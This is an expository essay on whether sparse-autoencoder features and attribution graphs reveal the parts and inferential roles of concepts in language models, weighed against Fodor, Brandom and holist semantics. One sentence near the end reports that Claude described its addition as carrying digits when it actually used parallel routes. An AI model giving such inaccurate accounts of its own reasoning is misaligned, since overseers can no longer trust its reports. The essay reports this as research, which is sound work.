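The sum over the other active components is an error in the reading of component i. It depends on which components are active together as well as on the angles between them. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) therefore multiplies three numbers: the overlap between two directions, how often both latents are active, and the average product of their strengths when they are. For example, if two directions have an overlap of 0.5, both latents are active on 1 per cent of tokens, and the average product is then 4, the result is 0.02. If the latents are never active together, the result is zero despite the overlap.

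Costa and Tolooshams also show that an SAE can make parts look more separate than they are in the model. Consider an SAE that reads each latent along the same direction that it uses to rebuild the activation, without adding a constant. If it rebuilds a sum of two latents perfectly, then

a₁ = d₁ · (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂) = a₁ + a₂(d₁ · d₂)

When a₂ is above zero, this can hold only if the two directions are perpendicular. In experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, SAEs with such restrictions reduced the overlap between latents that were active together. If a researcher finds that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular in an SAE of this type, the result may therefore reflect only the SAE and not the language model.

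The third requirement is the most important, and it answers the complaint that components of a sum can't cause anything. Suppose a model reads "She drew a blue square", and a researcher replaces the "blue" component with "red" and asks about the drawing. If the model's answers now describe a red shape that still has four sides, the colour component had an effect of its own. The researcher should then add the same "blue" vector to representations of circles, and of things that are seldom blue, such as bananas. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a constituent makes about the same contribution wherever it occurs, so a vector that changes the colour only of squares is a poor candidate for BLUE.

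### The feature composition view

Grindrod uses the term "feature composition view" for the idea that features are the parts of word meanings in a language model. On this view, the vector for "king" might consist of features for masculine, royal, leader and head of a family. The view could also explain how context changes a word's meaning. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove "ferocious" and "large" from the vector for "lion" and add "cuddly" and "soft". Unlike the parts of a traditional definition, features can be active at any strength. That may help with words that resist definition, but Grindrod points out that it is hard to see what "king" would mean with its royal feature at half strength.

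Grindrod argues that SAEs do not prove this view. Although they rebuild activations by adding latents together, it doesn't follow that the activations consist of those latents. In Grindrod's analogy, someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips are identical, and she can recombine them to make other words. But a strip that two words share reflects the font and the position of the letters on the page, not the words' meanings.

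The strips satisfy only the first requirement in an interesting way. They add up to the words, and anyone can pick them out, but swapping one strip for another never changes a word's meaning in a regular way. Grindrod accepts that people can usually interpret latents, unlike strips, and that this difference favours the feature composition view. Interpretation alone can't settle whether latents also behave differently from strips when a researcher swaps them.

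The four latents in Grindrod's *Moby-Dick* example, the word "growing", had these strengths:

| What the latent responds to | Share of its own maximum |
|---|---|
| Forms of "grow" | 45.44% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12.43% |
| Words that predict "me" or "myself" | 15.02% |
| Verbs connected with the body | 8.29% |

Each figure compares a latent's activation with that latent's own strongest activation, so we can't conclude that "grow" makes up 45 per cent of "growing". The last latent also had a misleading automatic label, which mentioned physical force or effort. Its strongest examples were phrases such as "his knees flexed" and "eyes fluttered shut", which apply a verb to a part of the body. This fits "growing grim about the mouth", but it describes how the word is used in that sentence rather than part of what "growing" means. Grindrod chose the example because so few latents were active,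 which should have made it an easy case for the feature composition view.

A researcher could still test whether the pieces have separate effects. If removing the "-ing" latent made the model continue as if the word were "grow", with the subject unchanged, the ending would be a part of the representation in a grammatical sense. This result would be plausible, since linguists already divide "growing" this way, but it would not show that the concept GROW has parts.

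### How sparsity creates false wholes

An SAE can also hide parts that the model does have. Suppose that a model represents colour and shape independently, and that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1. On the phrase "blue square", the activation is their sum, which has length √2. An SAE can rebuild it with one latent for each attribute or with a single composite latent that points along the sum. As with absorption, one latent costs less than two under the sparsity penalty, also called the L1 penalty:

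| Latents used | Strengths | L1 penalty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" and "square" | 1 and 1 | 2λ | 0 |
| "Blue square" | 1.41 | 1.41λ | 0 |

A composite latent reduces the sparsity penalty more when it combines more attributes. For three perpendicular attributes, the penalty is 1.73 with one composite latent instead of 3 with separate latents. SAEs that limit the number of active latents have a similar bias, since representing several attributes with one latent allows another latent to be active.

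Unlike absorption, composites can form even when neither attribute implies the other. Only the dictionary's size limits them. Three colours and three shapes need six latents if each attribute has its own, and nine if each combination does. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the numbers are 30 and 1,000. A small dictionary will probably keep the attributes separate, but a large one has room for composites, at least for common combinations.

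A latent for blue squares is therefore poor evidence that the model treats BLUE SQUARE as a unit. Researchers would expect to find such a latent even if every later layer read the colour and the shape separately.

### Taking latents apart

Larger dictionaries also cause splitting, in which several specific latents replace one general latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recall an early example in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. These are narrower kinds of base64 text, as spaniels are a kind of dog, so it would be a mistake to call them parts of the original. If anything, the specific latents contain the general one. Bussmann and colleagues point out that when a punctuation latent splits into latents for commas, full stops and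 question marks, each of them still includes the general direction for punctuation.

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only rearrange the information in smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If the error fell, the latent had added new information. If the error rose, the latent duplicated something the smaller SAE already represented. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller dictionary was incomplete as well as coarser.

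They then looked for parts in a large dictionary. They took the directions of its 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE to rebuild these directions from a dictionary of only 2,304 entries, which they called meta-latents. An average latent used four of them. These are some of the results:

| Latent | Some of its meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, German, words that begin with E |
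| Rugby | Sports activities, Ireland, words that begin with R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so the specific latents in the large dictionary seem to be built partly from the general ones in smaller dictionaries. In a test of the descriptions, a language model was given the meta-latents of one latent and had to choose that latent's description from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the four wrong options were random, so knowing the general topic was often enough to choose correctly.

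This is strong evidence against treating SAE latents as the indivisible units of a model's thought, but much weaker evidence that concepts have parts. The meta-latents explained only 55.47 per cent of the variation in the directions, and some of the pieces are associations that nobody would include in a concept's structure. Beginning with E is not part of what it is to be Einstein, for example, and Californian cities presumably appear because technology companies are based there.

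Leask and colleagues also decomposed the dictionary, not the model's processing of any text, so their work doesn't show whether the model uses the pieces separately. To test this, a researcher could remove the "German" piece from the Einstein direction while the model answers questions about where he was born and what he discovered. If only the answer about his birthplace gets worse, that piece has its own role in the model.

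### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE, which trains small dictionaries inside larger ones, was partly a response to composites and splitting. Bussmann and colleagues compared it with an SAE of the same size on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token:

| Measure | Matryoshka SAE | Standard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
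| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Its latents also overlapped less with each other, which suggests that fewer of them were composites. Training took about 50 per cent longer.

One of their tests comes closer to testing whether components are separable. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from examples in which profession and gender went together, as when every nurse was a woman. They then removed the latents for gender and checked whether the classifier became better at recognising profession independently of gender. Matryoshka latents did better on this test than the alternatives. Because they had added the classifier themselves, the result is evidence about whether gender and profession can be read separately, but not about whether the model's own later layers read them separately.

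It is also too early to treat the innermost dictionary as a list of basic concepts. Grindrod sampled latents from a Matryoshka SAE of Gemma-2-2B. The innermost group contained latents for forms of the verb "to be", but also for error handling in just-in-time compilation, a programming technique. The outermost group, which should hold the most specific latents, contained one for the word "the". Some of these automatic labels may be inaccurate, but training rewards the innermost latents for reconstructing many activations on their own, not for being simple or general in meaning.

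### The fat giraffe

Another objection is that even a well-behaved SAE may not find the properties a model computes with. For example, the first half of a model that draws animals might determine which animal the user wants and pass on about fifty numbers, for properties such as furriness, size and tail length. The second half would then draw whatever these numbers describe. An SAE trained on the second half would probably find latents for giraffes and elephants, because each is active on few drawings, whereas size and furriness matter to all of them. With a larger dictionary, it might find a latent for fat giraffes, which gave the objection its name.

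The drawing process would have no variable for any of these animals. If someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the model would draw one, even if it had never seen a unicorn in training. A catalogue of animal latents would not reveal this ability, because the SAE presents the giraffe as a basic unit when it is actually a combination of settings.

Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model, unlike this drawing program, can perform a vast number of tasks but performs only a few at a time, so properties that are always active within one task are still rare overall. A dictionary that must cover every task may have no room for a thousand animals and may keep the fifty properties instead. This defence is reasonable for small dictionaries but less convincing for the largest, which have had as many as 34 million latents. Another reply is that a list of animals can be useful even if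 the model doesn't compute with it. If the model behaves similarly within each case, a researcher can check its behaviour case by case.

Researchers can also turn the unicorn example into an experiment by setting candidate components to a combination absent from the training data and checking whether the model handles it sensibly. If it does, the model probably uses those components. If it handles only familiar combinations sensibly, the animal latents may be the better description.

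### Category hierarchies

Even a correct list of parts would leave out how they are arranged. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 that language models represent the hierarchy of categories through right angles. On their account, if every dog is an animal, then

animal · (dog − animal) = 0

where each word stands for the vector of that category, in a suitably rescaled space. The vector for "dog" is then the vector for "animal" plus something perpendicular to it. They found approximately this pattern in Gemma and Llama 3 for more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings.

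This looks like a geometric version of containment, since the dog vector includes the whole animal vector and a dot product recovers it, but averaging alone can produce the same pattern. Park and colleagues estimated the vector of a category from the vectors of its words. Take any four words whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, for example "salt", "roof", "Tuesday" and "robin". Their average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the average of the first two is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference between these is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is perpendicular to the average of all four. The average of "salt" and "roof" therefore includes the average of the whole set in the same way that the dog vector includes the animal vector, although the set is arbitrary. Vectors for unrelated words are often close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a researcher should check whether real categories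 fit the pattern better than random sets of the same sizes.

Some SAEs are designed around this geometry. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, a method that picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. The remainder is always perpendicular to the direction just subtracted, so an SAE of this kind can record "animal" first and then whatever distinguishes dogs. However, in the comparison by Cao and colleagues, this design had more absorption than a Top-K SAE, so a suitable geometry did not guarantee that the general latent was active when it should have been.

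### Binding fillers to roles

A list of active features also can't show who ate whom. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe how a network might keep track without Smolensky's tables, by giving each role its own matrix:

r = Ax + By

Here x is the vector for the octopus, y is the vector for the fish, and the matrices A and B move them into the positions for eater and eaten. Swapping the animals gives a different result. If A and B are random rotations, the moved vectors stay almost perpendicular, so a later layer can test whether the eater is an octopus by taking a dot product with Ax. The scheme suits transformers because attention also multiplies vectors by matrices before adding them to the residual stream, although the match isn't exact.

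If models do this, SAEs will make the catalogue of features longer and more confusing. An SAE would find one latent for the octopus as eater and another, nearly perpendicular to it, for the octopus as eaten. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A labelling tool might write "octopus" for both, and a researcher might take them for two atoms with the same content. Echo features could also mislead someone trying to make a model less toxic. The latent that best predicts toxic text might record that the previous word was toxic, and removing it could have little effect on the next word.

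Echoes can be evidence of systematicity. If the same matrix A relates every filler to its echo, the model has a general way of putting things into the eater role. A researcher could estimate A from twenty animals, use it to predict the echo of a twenty-first, and add the predicted vector to the activations. If the model's output then identifies the new animal as the eater, the role and the filler are separable in the model, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required of constituents. If the prediction fails, the model may have learned each combination separately.

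Some binding may not appear as a feature that a person could label. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a proposal that models attach the same arbitrary tag to two things that belong together, as a cloakroom gives matching numbers to a coat and its owner. Because the tag has no content, it may mark an octopus in one text and a senator in the next, and the examples that activate it most strongly would look random. Other relations exist only between positions. In BERT, the distances between word vectors reflect how far apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical structure. No single word's features carry this information, so a researcher has to compare the vectors of at least two words.

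### Curved and multi-dimensional features

Days of the week are a simple case in which dividing a vector into parts goes wrong. Models appear to arrange them in a circle, and Leask and colleagues mention that a cluster of SAE latents in GPT-2 together traces out such a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced, then Thursday, three days later, is at about (−0.90, 0.43). Thursday's vector is the sum of its components along the two axes, and a later layer can read each component. But neither component means anything alone, and different axes would give different ones. Mixtures of days don't mean anything either. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, whereas every day is at a distance of 1.

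*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a 2026 article from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how SAEs represent such shapes. Goodfire's researchers made artificial data containing rings, spheres and other surfaces, and varied the number of latents that an SAE could use at once. Sometimes each latent covered a single spot on the surface, which the article calls shattering. Sometimes a few shared latents served as coordinates for the whole surface. In intermediate cases, each latent covered a region and overlapped with its neighbours, and the researchers found this same pattern in real models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the representation of temperature forms a curve, with a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" active at one end and one for extreme heat active at the other.

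The labels "cold" and "heat" may both be accurate, but cold and heat are not parts of the concept TEMPERATURE, since a mild day is not a cold day plus a hot one. Goodfire therefore groups latents whose activity is statistically related and studies the space that each group spans. This method recovered several recognisable shapes in Llama. Latents can also be statistically related because texts happen to mention two things together, so a researcher should check that moving along a recovered curve, for example from cold to mild, changes the model's output in the same order.

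A network that represents the days of the week on a circle can operate on them systematically without any constituents. It can move any day forward by three days by rotating the day's vector about 154 degrees. The same rotation takes Monday to Thursday and Friday to Monday, so a network that can do one can do the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected such general abilities to come from shared parts, but here they come from the days' positions relative to each other. The small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113 relied on similar rotations.

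## Deciding whether features are nodes linked by inference

The example of the rotating days shows that relations can take the place of parts. Conceptual role semantics extends this idea to meaning in general. On this theory, a representation gets its meaning from its role in a system of inferences and other transitions. If this is true of features, researchers should interpret a feature by studying which other features it turns on and which conclusions it leads to.

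### Meaning as a role in inference

Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1953 that the inference from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit" is good as it stands, although a strict logician would say it leaves out the premise that all apples are fruit. He also argued that language could not do without such "material" inferences. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) describes how Robert Brandom built a theory of meaning on this idea. For Brandom, the meaning of "apple" depends on which inferences speakers treat as correct. Some of these inferences rule out other claims. For example, a speaker who says that an apple is red may not also claim that it is green.

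Brandom's theory is about words in a community, but philosophers of mind such as Ned Block apply the same idea to concepts. Block's example is the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who use the equation can't say much about what forces ultimately are, but they understand it because they know how to work out any one of the quantities from the other two.

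Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply this view to language models. They argue that many concepts don't get their meaning from the things they refer to. This is a reply to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people. It could chat about coconuts but couldn't pick one out, so Bender and Koller concluded that it lacked the meaning of "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill use the example of a postage stamp, which could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or be a pheromone used by intelligent ants. People can recognise all these cases without having considered them in advance, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

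The example shows that POSTAGE STAMP is more than a summary of what stamps look like, but it doesn't show that reference is irrelevant. Piantadosi and Hill accept this and treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They also conclude that nobody can tell which meanings a model has from its design or training text, because meanings depend on how the model's internal states relate to each other.

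### Church encoding

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), explain how a role could give something meaning by using Church encoding, a technique from mathematical logic for making one system mirror the behaviour of another. Most computer processors have no built-in fractions, for example, but a programmer can store the fraction a/b as the pair (a, b) and define two operations:

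(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac, bd)

To add a half and a third, the computer works out (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (3 + 2, 6) = (5, 6), which is five sixths. Nothing about the pair (1, 2) itself makes 1 the numerator. If the programmer had defined addition as (a + c, b + d), the same pairs could have represented steps east and steps north.

Logic provides an even smaller example. Take three symbols that do nothing except act on each other:

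K(x, y) = x

L(x, y) = y

M(p, q) = p(q, L)

K picks the first of two things and L picks the second. M lets its first input choose between its second input and L, so M(K, L) = K(L, L) = L. These are all the results for K and L:

| p | q | M(p, q) |
|---|---|---|
| K | K | K |
| K | L | L |
| L | K | L |
| L | L | L |

Nobody gave the system any information about truth, but M is AND if we read K as TRUE and L as FALSE, and OR if we read them the other way round. The roles inside the system fit both readings equally well, so we need something outside it to choose between them, such as whether a machine that uses the system prints "yes" after K or after L.

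A language model has far more features than this example, and probably far fewer such symmetries. Its features also affect which words it produces. Still, the example shows why a feature's internal role alone might not determine what the feature represents.

Piantadosi and colleagues think human concepts are vectors that get their meaning from their distances and angles to other vectors and from what the mind computes with them. This fits the Inferential Model, because the vector for POSTAGE STAMP doesn't have to contain the vector for LETTER.

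### Steering RED where COLOUR is silent

RED and COLOUR make a good test of the Inferential Model. Unlike containment, it allows the colour feature to be inactive while the red feature is active, as long as the network can draw the right conclusions about colour when a task requires them.

A researcher needs a passage that doesn't settle whether something has a colour, such as "The flask held an unknown gas", since many gases are colourless. She adds the red direction at the word "gas" and measures the colour feature there. Then she asks the model whether the gas is colourless.

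She has to be careful about overlap, because adding red may also add some colour. Suppose that the red direction r and the colour direction c both have length 1 and that r · c = 0.4. Adding 5r then raises the reading along c by 5 × 0.4 = 2 before the model has computed anything. She can avoid this by removing the overlap first:

r′ = r − (r · c)c

Since r′ · c = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, adding r′ leaves the colour reading unchanged at that point. The vector r′ is a geometric version of Fodor's residuum, the part of RED that remains without COLOUR. She should check that it still makes the model describe the gas as red. If it doesn't, she has removed something that the red feature needed, which favours containment. If it does, the results might be as follows:

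| Colour feature at "gas" in later layers | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The gas is not colourless | RED has an inferential link to COLOUR |
| Active | The gas is not colourless | Later layers add COLOUR whenever RED is active |
| Silent | Same as without steering | The red feature may only track the word "red" |
| Active | Same as without steering | The model doesn't use the colour feature to answer |

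A researcher should use a probe as well as a latent to confirm that COLOUR is inactive, because the red latent may have absorbed it. If the colour feature becomes active only when the model processes the question, she can suppress it at that point. If the answer then changes back, the model was using COLOUR to reach its conclusion.

Other controls would help show that the link is specific. Steering with a feature for poison should not affect the answer about colour. Steering with RED should also make the model deny that the gas is green, while steering with COLOUR should not make it favour red over green.

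### Attribution graphs

A steering test requires the researcher to guess in advance which features are linked, but she can use an attribution graph to find candidates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on an 18-layer language model, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

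They first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

The resulting "replacement model" only approximates the original, so for each prompt the researchers copied the original's attention patterns and added error nodes, which supply whatever the features miss. Nobody can interpret an error node, but these nodes show how much the explanation leaves out. Holding attention fixed let the researchers calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and the output. They then removed the weakest nodes and links and manually grouped features with similar roles.

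Their introductory example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas raised features for Texas, which then combined with features for capitals to raise features that promote the word "Austin". This suggests that Claude had not simply memorised the answer. Some of the capital features were fairly abstract, and one was also active on a question in Chinese about the capital of Guangdong. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

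The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in Claude itself:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress the capital features | Features that promote capitals weaken, but Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features that promote capitals | Claude gives an answer that isn't a capital |
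| Replace the Texas features with California features | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The swap is the most convincing of these results because it shows that the model can apply the same procedure to a different state. The researchers also tried places that are not US states, and some needed a stronger intervention, which suggests that they fit the procedure less naturally.

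Another example is closer to what philosophers mean by a conceptual link. Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for the word's meaning, the idea of an opposite and the language each contributed separately to the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave opposites of "hot". The synonym swap needed six times the features' natural strength, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary processing than the outputs alone suggest.

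Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Some chains of influence in a graph may not exist in the original model. The way they intervene also guarantees some agreement with the graph, so they treat changes in the model's output as the best evidence.

A missing link is also weak evidence. The feature for opposites seemed to influence "large" partly by changing the attention pattern, and these graphs cannot represent that because they treat attention as fixed. Anthropic researchers have since developed a way to break down attention as well. A graph also covers only one prompt, whereas a conceptual role is a pattern across many. One of the Texas features responds mainly to law and government in Texas, a focus that hardly matters for naming the capital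 but could matter a great deal in other prompts.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that models often skip the intermediate step in two-step tasks. They tested 18 kinds of task, using a method that reads off which words an activation favours to check whether the intermediate answer appeared in the residual stream. Llama 3 3B had to find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish, and the English opposite appeared first. But when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name didn't appear, even when the answer was right. The model was more likely to skip the intermediate step on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's vector gave roughly the vector for the answer.

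### When a link is an inference

"Salt" makes "pepper" more likely, and "apple" makes "fruit" more likely. An attribution graph could show both links in the same way, but only the link from "apple" to "fruit" is an inference. Salt on the table doesn't imply that there is pepper on it. A researcher should therefore ask the model whether there must be pepper on the table if there is salt, and not just measure how probable the word "pepper" becomes.

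Negation is another useful check. "There are no apples in the bowl" still mentions apples, so an associative link may activate the fruit feature as strongly as before. But the sentence doesn't imply that there is fruit in the bowl, and a model that outputs this conclusion is probably relying on association.

She should also test the link in reverse, since being an apple implies being a fruit but not the other way round. She can't read the direction of the implication from the arrows in an attribution graph, because they run from earlier layers to later ones regardless of which concept implies the other.

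A system that makes inferences can also use the conclusion of one inference as a premise in another. Lindsey and colleagues found an example of this when Claude completed "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==". Features for 4 + 5 promoted "9" as the output, but other features represented that there was another step, and later features used the 9 to reach 27. The model had to use the intermediate result in the calculation without giving it as the answer. This looks much more like inference than simple association between numbers.

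Models are unreliable at chaining, though. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B failed on 20 to 100 per cent of the two-step questions for which it could answer both steps separately. On a selection of four tasks, the failure rate was 39 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model and 18 per cent for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Newer models may well do better, but finding that a model has links from A to B and from B to C doesn't show that it can get from A to C.

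An inference doesn't always need an intermediate step. A model that goes directly from a film to a birth year has probably memorised the pairing, but people also go directly from "apple" to "fruit", and Sellars thought this was a perfectly good inference. What the model can do with the result matters more than the number of steps.

A model's explanation of its own reasoning is poor evidence about whether its features are linked by inference. Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, but its explanation described adding the ones and carrying the 1.

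Brandom would object that even a completely regular pattern of behaviour doesn't amount to meaning, because what speakers do can differ from what they ought to do. Suppose that a model always concludes that whales are fish. If its concept WHALE consists of whatever inferences it tends to make, this inference is part of the concept and isn't a mistake. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that a model gets its norms from training on human ratings, in which a low rating works as a kind of sanction. But people rate whole answers, often for their tone or usefulness, and a wrong inference can lead to an answer they like. It seems better to take the norms from the people who wrote the training text. The model is then wrong about whales because competent speakers reject the inference, but this means that the feature's content depends partly on something outside the network.

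### Which links fix content

Texas features lead to Austin, but someone who thinks Houston is the capital of Texas still has the concept TEXAS. So the link to Austin seems to be knowledge about Texas rather than part of the concept, while a link to STATE might be part of it. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, distinguishes localistic theories, on which only a few inferences identify a concept, from holistic ones, on which many or all do.

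A localist needs some principle for choosing the few inferences. The traditional answer is that they correspond to analytic truths, which are true because of what the words mean. "All bachelors are unmarried" is supposed to be analytic, whereas "brown cows are dangerous", if it is true, is true because of what the cows are like. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody can explain this distinction without going in a circle. We might call a sentence analytic if swapping synonyms can turn it into a logical truth, but it is hard to explain what makes two words synonyms without relying on analyticity again. Quine also thought people could in principle give up any statement, including the one about bachelors.

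Grindrod mentions Noam Chomsky's reply that whether there are analytic truths is an empirical question. A language model would be an obvious place to look for them. Arai and Tsugawa expect no difference between analytic links and other links, because a model learns about bachelors and brown cows from the same text, by the same procedure, with nothing to mark which statements are analytic. This doesn't follow, because the same procedure can produce different kinds of link if the text treats the two subjects differently, and writers presumably mention gentle brown cows more often than married bachelors.

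A researcher could compare how easily the links can be overridden. She might tell a model that brown cows are gentle in a certain valley, or that bachelors there are married, and check whether it still draws the usual conclusions. The link from BACHELOR to UNMARRIED would probably be harder to override. Quine could accept this result, because some beliefs are more firmly held than others. It would also be very hard to get a model to accept that there were no dogs last year, but nobody thinks that the existence of dogs last year is part of the meaning of "dog". If the researcher can measure only resistance to change, she hasn't found the distinction that localists need.

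Atomists avoid this problem, but anyone who thinks that some links fix content must either answer Quine or count them all.

### Fodor and Lepore against holism

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in the early 1990s that counting all of a concept's inferential links as part of its meaning has unacceptable consequences. One of their objections is that the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its parts, but its inferential role apparently doesn't come from the inferential roles of its parts. Someone who believes that brown cows are dangerous will infer DANGEROUS from BROWN COW, but not from BROWN or COW alone. Fodor and Lepore concluded that meaning can't be inferential role.

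A localist would reply that the inference to danger isn't part of the meaning, but this assumes the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine attacked. Brandom replies that language is less compositional than Fodor and Lepore suppose. That may be true of idioms and familiar phrases, but it helps less with "turquoise cow", which people understand the first time they hear it and have no special beliefs about.

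Their better-known objection is that meaning would be unstable. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen explain in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) that if every word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, changing one word changes them all. No two people have exactly the same vocabulary and beliefs, so no two would mean the same thing by any word, and it would be hard to see how people communicate.

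If a feature's content depended on all its links, interpretability would suffer just as badly. Each training step changes a network's weights, so a label that was correct before the step could be false after it. Features in two separately trained models could also never have the same content.

### Comparing nearest neighbours

A holist can reply that meanings only need to be similar, not identical. Fodor and Lepore answered that any two things are similar in some respect, so the holist has to say which respects count. Representing meanings as points in a space doesn't solve this problem if the dimensions stand for properties such as blueness, because the holist still has to decide which properties are basic enough to be dimensions. It is also unclear how to compare points in two spaces with different dimensions.

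Grindrod and colleagues point out that the dimensions of a language model's space don't usually stand for meanings. They propose ignoring a word's coordinates and looking at which words are closest to it. Rotating the space changes the coordinates but not the distances, so every word keeps its neighbours. Researchers can also compare lists of neighbours between spaces of different sizes.

Suppose that the five nearest neighbours of "dog" are "cat", "puppy", "wolf", "pet" and "bark" in one model, and "cat", "puppy", "wolf", "vet" and "lead" in another. A simple measure of overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different words in the two lists combined:

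overlap = 3 / (5 + 5 − 3) = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

Grindrod and colleagues tested how stable such lists are by adding text to a model's training material. They added a short story by Ernest Hemingway to a very long novel by Gertrude Stein, and separately added the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to a large sample of Wikipedia. Their published lists of neighbours give these overlaps, leaving out the word itself and ignoring capital letters:

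| Word | Text added | Shared neighbours | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| glass | Hemingway story | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| know | Hemingway story | 9 of 9 | 1 |
| atomism | Philosophy encyclopedia | 7 of 10 | 7/13 ≈ 0.54 |
| can | Philosophy encyclopedia | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The changes are mostly where we would expect. Stein used "glass" twice, and Hemingway used it five times in a story set in a café, so its neighbours changed from words like "chandeliers" to words like "saucer" and "waiter". "Know" occurs 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story, and its neighbours stayed in the same order. Grindrod and colleagues regard this sensitivity to new uses as an advantage, because meanings change.

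These results cover only four words. The Wikipedia models also start from random numbers, so training twice on the same text would give somewhat different lists. A researcher measuring the effect of new text should first find out how much the lists vary when the text stays the same. But the results count against the claim that any change in a system must change every meaning substantially.

Nearest neighbours are less helpful to conceptual role semantics, because words can be close without supporting the same inferences. In the Wikipedia model, the second-nearest neighbour of "can" is "must", with a similarity of 0.89, but "she can leave" and "she must leave" have very different consequences. A word could also keep all its neighbours while the inferences people draw from it changed. A researcher interested in inferential roles should instead use interventions to list the features that each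 feature most strongly affects, then calculate the overlap between those lists.

Fodor and Lepore would have a further objection when the lists contain features. We can match words in two models by their spelling, but features don't come with shared names. To know that both lists contain the same animal feature, we have to know what the two candidates represent, and according to the holist this depends on each candidate's own neighbours. The researcher can start by matching features that are active on the same texts. This seems sensible, but she is then using more than the relations between features to identify their contents.

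It is also unclear how much overlap is enough. Grindrod and colleagues think that communication may succeed by degrees. If someone says he likes peas and then gets marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like, a small difference in meaning has become noticeable. A researcher who wants to reuse a label on a retrained model can do an equivalent check by testing whether steering with the feature still has the effects expected from the label.

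### Whether features can be counted

Grindrod rejects the feature composition view and extends this holism to SAE features, treating them as further nodes in the same network as words. Nodes that are closer in meaning have stronger links. Such a network must have separate nodes, but features are directions in a continuous space, and there is always another direction between any two. If every direction counted as a feature, there would be infinitely many features, and none would have a nearest neighbour.

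Grindrod answers that most directions don't mean anything. We should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between the features for salt and air conditioning, or even between those for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, which lie close together in one of Anthropic's models. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as the threshold for being "tall", may be continuous.

This is convincing for salt, but Llama's representation of temperature forms a curve, and intermediate points on it presumably stand for intermediate temperatures. The holist could treat the whole curve as a single node. The node's links would then depend on position along the curve, so one end might link to coats and the other to sunburn.

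Dictionary size causes a more practical problem. Suppose that the nearest neighbours of a dog latent in a small SAE are latents for cats, wolves, horses, sheep and foxes. A larger SAE trained on the same model might also have latents for spaniels, poodles, terriers, beagles and collies, which could all be closer to the dog latent than the other animals' latents are. The two lists of neighbours would then not overlap, even though the model is the same. Researchers should therefore compare neighbour lists only between dictionaries of the same size, or use neurons, whose number is part of the model's design.

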